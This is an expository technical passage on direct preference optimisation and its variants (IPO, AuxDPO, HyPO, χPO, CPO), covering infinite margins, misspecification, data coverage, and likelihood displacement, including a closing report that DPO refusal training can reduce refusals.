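The loss is lowest when $\sigma(m) = k/n$, or $m = \log\frac{k}{n-k}$. If four people out of five prefer the first answer, the best margin is $\log 4$, about 1.39. If all five prefer it, the loss is $5\log(1+e^{-m})$, which keeps falling as the margin grows, so the best margin is infinite.

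A margin of $m$ divides the odds of the rejected answer against the preferred one by $e^{m/\beta}$, relative to the reference policy. As $m$ grows without limit, these odds go to zero for every positive $\beta$, even a large one meant to keep the policy close to the reference. In that limit, the optimal policy never gives the rejected answer. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) identified this problem in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* and noted that it can arise even when people disagree. For example, if 80% of people prefer an answer, five labels will all favour it about a third of the time.

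When each pair has only one label, the data cannot show disagreement, and the DPO loss treats that label as certain. But these labels are unreliable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their judgements after three days. They chose the same answer again in 73.9% of the cases where they had called it much better, and in 58.6% of those where they had called it slightly better.

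Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) proved a version of the result for whole datasets in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*. They assumed that no answer appears in more than one pair and that the policy has a separate parameter for every answer. Under these assumptions, every minimum of the DPO loss has infinite margins, whatever the value of beta. Beta still affects how fast training approaches such a minimum.

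Conflicting labels can give DPO a finite optimum, and Holliday and colleagues use a 1957 theorem by Ford to say when. For each prompt, an arrow runs from one answer to another if at least one annotator preferred the first. DPO has a finite optimum if the arrows provide a route from every answer to every other. In CoVal, 1,320 of the 1,399 prompts meet this condition. A pair with a single label never does, because it has an arrow in only one direction. Real networks share parameters across prompts, so labels on similar pairs can limit one another's margins, and the theorem of Fisch and colleagues overstates how freely each margin can grow. Fisch and colleagues reply that a policy with billions of parameters and about one label per pair comes close to their assumptions.

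In practice, early stopping hides the problem. A pair's weight in the gradient shrinks as its margin grows, and at a margin of 6 it is only about 0.002. Each further unit of margin multiplies the total number of steps needed by roughly 2.7, so a run of a few passes over the data ends with finite margins. The policy may still have moved far from the reference model. With a beta of 0.1, a margin of 3 means the odds between the two answers have changed by a factor of $e^{30}$, or about $10^{13}$. The result also depends on the learning rate and the number of steps, so beta alone no longer controls the trade-off between reward and divergence.

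### Identity preference optimisation

Azar and colleagues traced the problem to what DPO and RLHF maximise. Under the Bradley-Terry model, both methods maximise an answer's average log-odds of winning a comparison, minus the KL penalty. Log-odds have no upper limit. Raising the chance of winning from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 to the log-odds, while raising it from 50% to 60% adds only 0.4.

Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), maximises the chance of winning itself:

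$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Here $\mu$ is the distribution that supplied the answers for comparison. The reward of an answer is its win rate, the average chance that people prefer it to an answer drawn from $\mu$. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so the optimal log-ratios of two answers differ by at most $1/\beta$.

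To avoid reinforcement learning, IPO uses the same rearrangement as DPO. Let $h$ be the log-ratio of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. At the optimum, $h$ equals the difference in win rates divided by beta. The win rates are unknown, but Azar and colleagues proved that individual labels can replace them in a squared loss if both answers come independently from $\mu$. Each pair enters the loss in both orders, with a target of $1/\beta$ in one order and 0 in the other. The two squares combine, up to a constant, into

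$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right].$$

A log-ratio difference above $1/(2\beta)$ now raises the loss, so training reduces the difference toward that value. The target for the margin $\beta h$ is always 1/2. The table gives the best margin when a dataset contains many labels for a single pair.

| Share preferring the first answer | DPO margin | IPO margin |
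|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.30 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.49 |
| 100% | infinite | 0.50 |

If two answers have equal reference probabilities and everyone prefers the same one, IPO gives that answer a probability of 0.51 at a beta of 10, 0.62 at 1 and 0.993 at 0.1. DPO's optimum gives it a probability of 1 at all three values.

Azar and colleagues confirmed the difference on a toy problem in which A beat B, B beat C and A beat C, once each. After 18,000 steps, DPO had moved all the probability to A at every beta they tried, while IPO stayed near the reference policy when beta was large. They didn't train any language models, so the experiment illustrates the algebra but doesn't show that IPO produces better answers.

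IPO's fixed target also has a drawback. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that the target margin is the same for every pair, whether the preferred answer is far better or barely better. IPO therefore separates the answers too much in near-ties and too little in clear wins.

### Which answers did people compare?

IPO drops the Bradley-Terry formula but still gives each answer a single score. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that IPO is RLHF with the average win rate as the reward. In an evenly sampled cycle, every answer has a win rate of 1/2, so IPO leaves the reference policy unchanged, as DPO does.

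An answer's win rate also depends on its opponents. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, studied this through IPO's exact solution, in which the reward of answer $i$ is $\sum_j \mu_j P(i \succ j)$, where $\mu_j$ is the probability of sampling answer $j$. In one of their constructions, 55% of people prefer A to B, 55% prefer A to C, and 95% prefer B to C, so A beats both B and C. If the three answers are sampled equally often, however, A's win rate is 0.53 and B's is 0.63, because B beats C by such a large margin. With equal reference probabilities and a beta of 0.1, IPO then makes B about 2.7 times as likely as A. If people's preferences stay the same but 90% of the sampled answers are A, and B and C make up 5% each, A becomes about 1.3 times as likely as B.

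Chen and colleagues proved that no fixed sampling distribution guarantees that an answer that beats all others will rank first. Whenever such an answer exists, some distribution ranks it first, but finding that distribution requires some prior knowledge of the preferences. The choice of sampling distribution doesn't affect the order if preferences are strongly transitive, meaning that when A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, A beats C at least as often as A beats B and as B beats C. Bradley-Terry preferences satisfy this condition. Under strong transitivity, sampling can still change how far apart the answers' probabilities are.

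DPO's optimum depends on the sampling distribution unless human preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't remove the dependence.

*Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) cites a proof that IPO amounts to a search for a Nash equilibrium when new comparisons are drawn from the policy during training. At that equilibrium, neither of two competing policies can gain by changing. Chen and colleagues found that repeated rounds of this training may never converge to this equilibrium. With cyclic preferences the policy can circle it, and with strongly transitive preferences the policy can put nearly all its probability on one answer. A fixed reference policy and a larger share of older data make both outcomes less likely.

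### Does a separate reward model help?

RLHF normally fits its reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss, so cycles and disagreement in preferences affect RLHF too. Azar and colleagues proved that DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policy even when preferences violate the Bradley-Terry model, provided that a finite best-fitting reward exists. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes the Bradley-Terry model as a smooth approximation to partly cyclic preferences, and its data pipeline corrects or gives less weight to labels that create cycles.

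Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF is safer than DPO in practice when every label for a pair of responses favours the same one. The reward difference that best fits such labels is infinite under both methods, but in RLHF developers regularise the reward model, which keeps the difference finite. The KL penalty can then still hold the policy near the reference model, with beta controlling how strongly. DPO loses this protection because it has no separate reward model to regularise.

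The extra network provides no protection by itself. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, give an example with true rewards of 1 for A and 0 for B and C. The dataset compares A with B 1,000 times but A with C only once. Whichever answer wins that single comparison gets an infinitely higher fitted reward than the other. C wins with probability 0.27, and a policy trained on these rewards then prefers the wrong answer. Ouyang and colleagues had already seen reward models get worse on held-out data after one pass through the training set. Stopping after that pass is also early stopping, but it has a practical advantage over stopping DPO early because developers can check the reward model on held-out comparisons and then choose beta separately. Zhu and colleagues instead replace the hard labels with probabilities that the model updates as it trains, so that a rarely compared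 pair has little influence.

Fisch and colleagues added this kind of protection to DPO by training the policy so that its differences in implicit reward match those of an explicit reward model. These target differences are finite, and training needs no sampling from the policy. A more cautious version uses several reward models to allow for errors in any one of them. These methods, especially the cautious version, performed significantly better than DPO and IPO on biased preference data and about as well on unbiased data.

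## When does DPO reach the same model as RLHF?

DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policy in theory, but training a real network on a real dataset may not reach it. Even if human preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and each pair has enough labels to show how often people disagree, the network may be unable to express the optimal policy, and the dataset may leave out answers that the policy could shift probability to. Yang and colleagues argue that the equivalence also requires a reference policy that is already good enough, but that condition matters for agreement with annotators, not with RLHF.

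### When the network cannot express the optimum

A network computes the probabilities of all answers from the same parameters, and there are far more possible answers than parameters. Most reward functions therefore do not exactly match any implicit reward that a given network can produce.

Gopalan and colleagues worked out what DPO does in this situation. Let $r^*$ be the true reward, $n_{ij}$ the number of comparisons between answers $i$ and $j$, and $p_{ij}(r) = \sigma(r_i - r_j)$ the Bradley-Terry probability that people prefer $i$. With plentiful labels, DPO chooses the reward $r$ that minimises

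$$\sum_{i,j} n_{ij}\; d_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{ij}(r^*)\,\|\,p_{ij}(r)\big)$$

among the rewards that the network can express, where $d_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence between two yes-or-no probabilities. In geometric terms, DPO projects the true reward onto the set of expressible rewards. If the true reward belongs to that set, every term can be zero at once and the counts make no difference. Otherwise the counts decide which expressible reward is nearest, and a pair that people compared often pulls the result towards itself.

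The counterexample has three answers, with rewards equivalent to 1 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C. The reference policy gives each answer a probability of one third. The network has a single parameter $\theta$, and it gives A, B and C probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so raising the probability of A lowers that of B, and vice versa. The implicit reward of A exceeds that of C by $\beta\theta$, so comparisons of A with C pull $\beta\theta$ towards 1. Comparisons of B with C pull it towards −2, and comparisons of A with B pull it towards −0.5.

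If almost all the comparisons are between A and C, DPO settles near $\beta\theta = 1$. The table shows the resulting policies for $\beta = 1$.

| Policy | A | B | C | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| DPO, almost all comparisons between A and C | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.85 |
| DPO, all three pairs equally common | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 1.17 |
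| RLHF with the same network and the true reward | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 1.42 |
| Optimal policy for an unrestricted network | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 1.58 |

With the lopsided data, DPO cuts the probability of the best answer from 0.33 to 0.09 and leaves the policy worse than the reference. The labels are correct and unlimited and the minimisation is exact, so a different mix of comparisons would help, but more data of the same kind or a better optimiser would not. If the other two pairs are equally common, DPO moves in the wrong direction only when comparisons of A with C exceed about 65% of the data. Answers drawn at random from this reference policy would produce all three pairs equally often, so the failure requires comparisons from another source, such as a public dataset of other models' answers.

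RLHF does better here because its second stage maximises the true objective within the same one-parameter family. This advantage depends on an accurate reward model, but the reward model is also a network and can only express some rewards. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) finds that RLHF does at least as well as DPO if the reward model can express the true reward but the policy network cannot express the optimal policy. If the policy network can express the optimal policy but the reward model cannot express the true reward, DPO still finds the optimum, while RLHF may optimise a wrong reward. If neither network can express its target, neither method is consistently better, though they perform identically when the two networks can express matching sets of rewards.

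The same paper finds that RLHF can also need less data than DPO. Suppose the reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features and there are $n$ comparisons. DPO's estimation error is at least of order $d/n$, whereas restricting the reward model to a few features can reduce the error to about $k \log d / n$. With 10 relevant features out of 1,000, the numerator falls from 1,000 to about 69. Developers don't normally restrict reward models this way, so this advantage of RLHF is mostly theoretical.

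### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues' remedy starts from the fact that a restricted network doesn't use every detail of the reward under RLHF either. When beta is large and the policy stays near the reference, adding an offset $u(y)$ to the reward of each answer leaves the RLHF policy unchanged if

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[u(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big] = 0.$$

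In the example, the gradients for A, B and C are 1, −1 and 0, so the condition holds whenever A and B have the same offset. The true rewards (1, 2, 0) then split into (−0.5, 0.5, 0), which the network can express, and the offsets (1.5, 1.5, 0). Their sum reproduces all three differences in reward, so the result no longer depends on how often each pair appears. The part the network can express favours B, as RLHF does.

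AuxDPO trains the policy and the offsets together. It adds $u(y_w) - u(y_l)$ to the margin in the DPO loss, and a penalty keeps the offsets close to satisfying the condition above. Gopalan and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data and a large enough beta, the policy that minimises this loss is as close as desired to the RLHF policy.

The proof applies only loosely to large models. These models have far more parameters than the dataset has answers, so the gradients of different answers are probably linearly independent. In that case, only offsets of zero satisfy the condition exactly on the training data, and AuxDPO would reduce to DPO. The proof doesn't cover the version of AuxDPO for large models, which applies the condition as a soft penalty within each batch and stops the offsets from shrinking to zero.

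Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions with ten options each. The model answered 25.4% correctly before this training. DPO raised the score to 27.1%, IPO to 31.7% and AuxDPO to 39.3%. DPO made the model worse in five of the ten subjects they list, including history and law, while AuxDPO improved it in all ten. The gap between the two methods was smaller when training used MMLU-Pro's own questions, with DPO reaching 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%.

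They also tried training only the last block of the network, or a small adapter inside it. AuxDPO did significantly better than DPO in these runs, as the theory would predict for a more restricted network. But none of the experiments includes RLHF, so they don't show whether AuxDPO's gains come from moving closer to the RLHF policy.

### Answers that the data leave out

The DPO loss depends only on the answers in the dataset. An answer that never appears there can gain any amount of probability without changing the loss, as long as the probabilities of the other answers stay in the same proportion to one another.

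Suppose the reference policy gives A and B a probability of 0.495 each and C a probability of 0.01. The true rewards of A and B are 1 and 0, beta is 1, and people have compared only A with B. The DPO loss is lowest when A is about 2.7 times as likely as B. Policies that give A, B and C probabilities of (0.72, 0.27, 0.01) and (0.0073, 0.0027, 0.99) both meet this condition. The second policy's KL divergence from the reference is about 4.5, and it would grow without limit as C's reference probability approached zero.

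RLHF's reward model has no information about C either, so its score for C is a guess. But RLHF applies the KL penalty to answers sampled from the policy, including any C. Even if the reward model wrongly gives C a score of 2, the RLHF optimum gives C a probability of only about 4%.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, turned this difference into a theorem. Their condition for DPO, global coverage, requires a constant $C$ such that

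$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C$$

for every prompt, every answer and every policy that the network can express. They proved that offline methods such as DPO and IPO cannot guarantee the optimal policy without it. For RLHF, the bound need only hold for policies within a limited KL divergence of the reference, because RLHF can measure and control that divergence.

Neither condition is easy to meet with a useful constant. A language model gives every sequence of tokens a nonzero probability, so a constant exists, but it is enormous for long answers. Limiting the KL divergence still allows large increases in the probability of individual answers. A policy at a divergence of 1 that gives some answer a probability of 0.1 may have raised that answer's probability by a factor of about $e^{10}$, or 22,000.

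Gopalan and colleagues object that Song and colleagues proved only that a bad policy with a low loss exists, not that DPO would ever produce it. Training starts at the reference policy, and in the example above the loss does not reward moving to C. But with shared parameters, fitting A and B can also move the policy to C. Coverage alone is also not enough. In the one-parameter counterexample, DPO picks the wrong answer even though no probability can rise by more than a factor of 3.

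One remedy is to bring back some sampling. Song and colleagues' hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO) keeps the DPO loss on the fixed pairs and adds a KL penalty on answers that the policy generates during training. It needs no new labels or reward model. On Reddit summaries, HyPO had a higher GPT-4 win rate than DPO and diverged less from the reference policy. It also beat DPO on general chat benchmarks. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* describes a more thorough change, iterative DPO, in which the current policy generates new answers for labelling before each round of training, so the dataset is updated as the policy changes. Lanchantin and colleagues' large gain from newly generated answers fits this account.

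### A stronger penalty for leaving the data

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, keep the dataset fixed and change the loss instead. With $z = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$, DPO scores an answer by $\beta \log z$. Their method, chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO), scores it by

$$\beta\,(z + \log z).$$

The extra term matters when $z$ is large. Suppose beta is 0.1 and one answer stays at its reference probability. For another answer to score one point higher, its probability must rise by a factor of 22,000 under DPO, but only 8.8 under χPO. Wrongly scoring a rare answer as excellent therefore does much less damage under χPO.

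The new score comes from the same rearrangement as DPO's, applied to a different RLHF objective. Huang and colleagues add a second penalty to the KL divergence, the chi-squared divergence

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - 1\right)^2.$$

Adding a chi-squared penalty to the KL term limits how much errors in the learned reward can grow when the policy changes. A reward learned from the reference policy's answers has some average error on those answers. On another policy's answers, that error can grow by at most a factor of about $\sqrt{1 + D_{\chi^2}}$, where $D_{\chi^2}$ is the chi-squared divergence of that policy from the reference. The penalty is therefore largest where the learned reward is least reliable. The KL term remains because it keeps every probability above zero,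 which is required to write the reward in terms of the policy. As in standard DPO, the normalising term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared.

In return, χPO has a guarantee that DPO lacks. For any comparison policy $\pi'$, let $C(\pi')$ be the average of $\pi'/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ over answers drawn from $\pi'$. With a suitable beta and $n$ preference pairs, the expected reward of the χPO policy is lower than that of $\pi'$ by at most order $\sqrt{C(\pi')/n}$. The data therefore need to cover only the policy one hopes to match, whereas DPO's corresponding bound depends on the worst-covered policy the network can express.

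The guarantee requires that the network can express the optimum under the new penalty and that implicit rewards stay within a known range. The best beta depends on $C(\pi')$, which nobody knows in advance, and the bound grows exponentially with the range of the true rewards. Huang and colleagues proved that no method can offer a guarantee of this kind if preferences don't come from a single reward.

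Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four answers. In a version with ten preference pairs, the reference policy gives a safe answer with reward 0.5 a probability of 0.5. Two rare answers, one with reward 1 and the other with reward 0, have a probability of 0.05 each, and a common bad answer with reward 0 has the remaining 0.4. The dataset may well contain neither rare answer, and then it provides no evidence of which one is good. If training favours the wrong one, DPO with a beta of 0.1 puts 94% of its probability on that answer, for an expected reward of 0.03. With the same error, χPO gives that answer only 26% and the safe one 72%, for an expected reward of 0.36, slightly above the reference policy's 0.30. A larger beta would prevent DPO's failure in this small case, but they also constructed a harder case in which no beta does.

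The experiments used a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model trained on Reddit summaries, with GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives some of the win rates against a common baseline.

| Beta | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual setting for DPO, a beta of 0.05 and one pass, the difference between DPO and χPO is within the margin of error. χPO is far more robust to long training and small betas, but the same beta gives it a stronger penalty than DPO, so the lower rows partly compare different strengths of regularisation. χPO also has a different, more cautious optimum than standard RLHF, so it doesn't bring DPO closer to RLHF.

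### Does the reference policy have to be good already?

Yang and colleagues' argument concerns the gap between the log-probabilities of the two answers in a pair,

$$\delta_\pi = \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi(y_l \mid x).$$

The gap is positive when the policy makes the preferred answer more likely than the rejected one. At the RLHF optimum it equals $\delta_{\mathrm{ref}} + \Delta r/\beta$, where $\delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy's gap and $\Delta r$ is the difference in reward. The optimal gap can be negative if the reference policy strongly favours the rejected answer. For example, with $\delta_{\mathrm{ref}} = -3$, $\Delta r = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, it is $-3 + 1/0.5 = -1$.

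Yang and colleagues claim that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only if the optimal gap is positive for every pair in the data. Otherwise, they argue, RLHF stops at the negative gap while DPO keeps increasing it, so the two methods have different objectives.

This "only if" claim is wrong for the data that the equivalence assumes. With a difference in reward of 1, about 73% of annotators choose the higher-reward answer and 27% choose the other. A large dataset therefore contains the pair in both orders, and the DPO loss is lowest when $\sigma(m) = 0.73$, which gives a margin of $m = 1$. Since $m = \beta(\delta_\pi - \delta_{\mathrm{ref}})$, the best gap is again −1, as in RLHF, and the calculation does not depend on the gap's sign.

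Yang and colleagues' proof miscounts the labels. They start from the RLHF policy, raise the gap a little and show that the DPO loss falls, but they include the pair only in the order that favours $y_w$. In that order, raising the margin from 1 to 2 lowers the loss from 0.31 to 0.13, but with both orders in their proper proportions, the loss rises from 0.58 to 0.66. The one-sided calculation would also rule out equivalence for a good reference policy, because a one-sided loss always falls as the gap grows. The "if" half of their theorem relies on the maximum-likelihood condition, which needs both orders. Elsewhere in the appendix they acknowledge that the substitution behind DPO is valid whatever the sign of the gap, and they write DPO's optimal gap as $\delta_{\mathrm{ref}} + \Delta r/\beta$.

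One-sided labels do separate DPO from RLHF, as the previous section explained, but they do so whether the reference policy is good or bad.

Yang and colleagues show that a model can match RLHF without matching the annotators' preferences. In the example, training raises the preferred answer's probability from 0.05 to 0.37 times that of the rejected answer, so the policy still favours the answer that most people rejected. A falling DPO loss does not reveal this. RLHF has the same problem, as they concede, because the KL penalty keeps the policy near a poor reference. Lowering beta to 0.3 would make the optimal log-probability gap slightly positive, but it would also let the policy move further from the reference on every other answer.

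A poor reference model can also slow DPO down. For a pair with a single label, the reference model might give the preferred response a log-probability 47 lower than the rejected one. With a beta of 0.1, by the time the trained model gives both responses the same probability, the implicit reward margin is 4.7 and the pair's weight in the gradient has fallen from 0.5 to 0.009. Training may well end before the model ranks the preferred response higher.

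Yang and colleagues measured the optimal gap for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at a beta of 0.1 and found that it was zero or negative for 45.5% of the pairs. That figure depends heavily on the scale of the rewards. The average of $\Delta r/\beta$ was only 0.20, which implies an average difference in reward of 0.02. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people would then choose the preferred answer about 50.5% of the time. Either the labels are close to random or, more likely, the scores are not on the Bradley-Terry scale, and larger rewards would lower the 45.5% figure. A negative gap may also just mean that people preferred the longer answer. The reference gaps had a standard deviation of about 47, and if each token has a probability of 0.5, an answer needs only 68 extra tokens to lower its log-probability by that much.

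### Constrained preference optimisation

To make the policy favour the preferred answers outright, Yang and colleagues add a term to the RLHF objective that rewards a larger gap, with a weight of $\gamma$. The resulting method, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), subtracts

$$\gamma\left(\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} + \frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

from the margin in the DPO loss, so the policy needs a larger gap to reach the same loss. A large enough $\gamma$ makes the optimal gap positive for every pair. CPO therefore departs from the standard RLHF optimum on purpose.

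The formula is unusable for whole answers as written. With the paper's $\gamma$ of 0.25, a 100-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of 0.5 would contribute more than $10^{29}$. Every pair would then keep its full weight throughout training, as in unlikelihood training. A working version presumably rescales the probabilities, for example by averaging over tokens.

On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, CPO won 32.6% of comparisons and DPO won 28.9%. Their 90% confidence intervals don't overlap. CPO had a small lead on AlpacaEval 2, with 26.6% to DPO's 25.1% after a correction for answer length.

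CPO's lead over DPO grew when the researchers degraded the reference policy by fine-tuning it on the rejected answers from 20%, 30% or 40% of the dataset. They then ran both methods on the remaining pairs with their correct labels. DPO's length-corrected win rates were 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0%, while CPO's were 27.6%, 27.4% and 24.3%. A bad starting point hurts DPO, but the test includes no RLHF run, so it doesn't show that RLHF would have done better.

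Another experiment casts doubt on their explanation for CPO's success. Yang and colleagues trained a version of DPO that replaces every negative reference gap with zero, which pushes the policy directly towards a positive gap. If negative gaps were the main problem, this version should have recovered most of CPO's benefit. It won 23.9% of its length-corrected comparisons, against 34.0% for CPO under the same judge, so much of CPO's advantage must come from some other effect of its margin.

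## Why can the preferred answer become less likely?

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so it can fall while both answers become less likely. Suppose the reference policy gives each answer in a pair a log-probability of −10. After some training, the preferred answer is at −12 and the rejected one at −20. With a beta of 0.1, the margin has risen from 0 to 0.8 and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.37, yet the preferred answer is about seven times less likely than before. A policy that raised the preferred answer to −2 and left the rejected one at −10 would have the same loss.

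*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a training run in which both preferred and rejected answers became less likely. GPT-2 Medium was trained on 100 pairs of Anthropic dialogues. Between the first pass over the data and the thousandth, the average log-probability fell from −247 to −308 for preferred answers and from −259 to −437 for rejected ones. Training doesn't normally run for a thousand passes, but the average for preferred answers had already fallen by 33 after a hundred.

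Several groups had noticed that preferred answers can become less likely during DPO training before *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) gave the first systematic account. The paper uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the average log-probability of preferred answers while the loss also falls. Displacement is benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

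### Where the probability goes

When both answers in a pair become less likely, other answers must gain the probability, and the DPO loss doesn't control which ones do.

The preferred answer can become less likely partly because of how a model turns scores into next-token probabilities. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and training pushes down the last one. The gradient lowers that token's score and raises every other score in proportion to the token's current probability. One large step changes the probabilities to about 0.80, 0.14, 0.06 and 0.002. The most likely token gains 0.10, mostly from the second and third tokens, because the rejected token started at only 0.01. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes this as the squeezing effect and shows that it gets stronger as the rejected token becomes less likely.

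Where the two answers share the same preceding text, DPO's upward push on the preferred token cancels this effect. After they diverge, nothing offsets it at the rejected answer's positions. Because the network uses the same parameters for all text, the effect can spread beyond the rejected answer.

*Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) measured how DPO changed log-probabilities in Pythia-410M, again with Anthropic dialogues. The log-probability of preferred answers fell by 11.9, that of rejected answers by 26.4 and that of unrelated answers by 27.6. The log-probability of the outputs that were already most likely under the model rose by 5.9.

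A long answer, with a log-probability of −247 for example, has almost no probability to lose. A fall in its probability still matters because it reflects changes in next-token probabilities, which also affect similar answers that the model might actually write.

### Training towards "No" and getting "Yes"

The preferred answer can become less likely even when each answer is a single token and the two pushes happen at the same position. Razin and colleagues tested this case with prompts that state an opinion and ask the model whether it agrees. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt, and repeated this for ten prompts. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over the ten runs.

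| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Some tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | "yes" and other spellings of it |

The displacement in the last row is benign because the probability moved to tokens with the same meaning. In the other three rows, where the preferred and rejected tokens have similar meanings, some of the probability moved to tokens with the opposite meaning. Earlier work blamed displacement on limited model capacity, on interference between many examples or tokens, or on the initial fine-tuning. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, displacement occurred with only one example and one token, and it also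 occurred without the initial fine-tuning and with IPO in place of DPO.

Their explanation concerns the geometry of the model's internal vectors. The network turns the text so far into a vector, or list of numbers, called the hidden embedding. Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector, called the unembedding, and the token's score is the inner product of the two. To widen the gap between the scores of "No" and "Never", training moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. This also changes every other token's score, depending on how well its vector aligns with that direction.

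Suppose "No" is the preferred answer and "Never" the rejected one, and each word has two coordinates, one for negation and one for how naturally it serves as a short reply. "No" is (1, 1), "Never" is (1, −1) and "Yes" is (−1, 2). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (0, 2), where negation has cancelled out because both words share it. If a training step moves the model's hidden state by this difference, with the word vectors held fixed, it adds 2 to the score of "No", subtracts 2 from that of "Never" and adds 4 to that of "Yes". If "No" starts at a probability of 0.85, "Yes" at 0.12 and "Never" at 0.03, "No" drops to 0.49 and "Yes" rises to 0.51. The DPO loss still falls, because "No" has gone from 28 times as likely as "Never" to about 1,500 times as likely. Real vectors have thousands of coordinates, but the same cancellation occurs when two answers share most of their meaning.

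### The CHES score

For longer answers, it helps to look at a single small training step on one pair. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers. DPO moves the parameters along $g_w - g_l$, so the change in the preferred answer's log-probability is proportional to

$$\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l.$$

The second term measures how much lowering the rejected answer's probability also lowers the preferred answer's. If the second term is larger than the first, the preferred answer becomes less likely.

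Comparing full gradients for every pair is expensive. Razin and colleagues treated the hidden embeddings as if training could adjust them directly, and derived a cheaper measure, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. With $H_w$ and $H_l$ for the sums of the hidden embeddings over all positions in each answer,

$$\mathrm{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2.$$

The score is the expression for the gradients with its sign reversed and the gradients replaced by the embeddings. A high score means the model represents the two answers similarly, so the preferred answer is likely to lose probability. Computing the scores takes one pass over the dataset and no training.

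To test the score, the researchers used it to rank the pairs in UltraFeedback, took subsets of 512 pairs at five points in the ranking, and trained a model on each. Without exception, the higher a subset's scores, the more probability its preferred answers lost, while those in the lowest-scoring subsets gained probability. Neither the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other nor the similarity of their final embeddings predicted the drops. Because the score adds up over tokens, high-scoring pairs often had a longer rejected answer, so the researchers corrected for length when they used the score to select data.

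Interactions between preference pairs can make displacement worse. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) found that one gradient step on a single pair made the preferred answer and a semantically similar one more likely, while the probabilities of other answers barely changed. After a step on a whole dataset, many preferred answers became less likely. The researchers attribute this to updates for one answer also affecting related answers.

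### Refusal training that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues then showed that displacement can undo safety training. They took unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a safety benchmark, and had each model write two answers per prompt. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as preferred. When both answers were refusals or neither was, a reward model chose the preferred one. The models already refused most of these prompts, so more than 70% of the pairs were two refusals.

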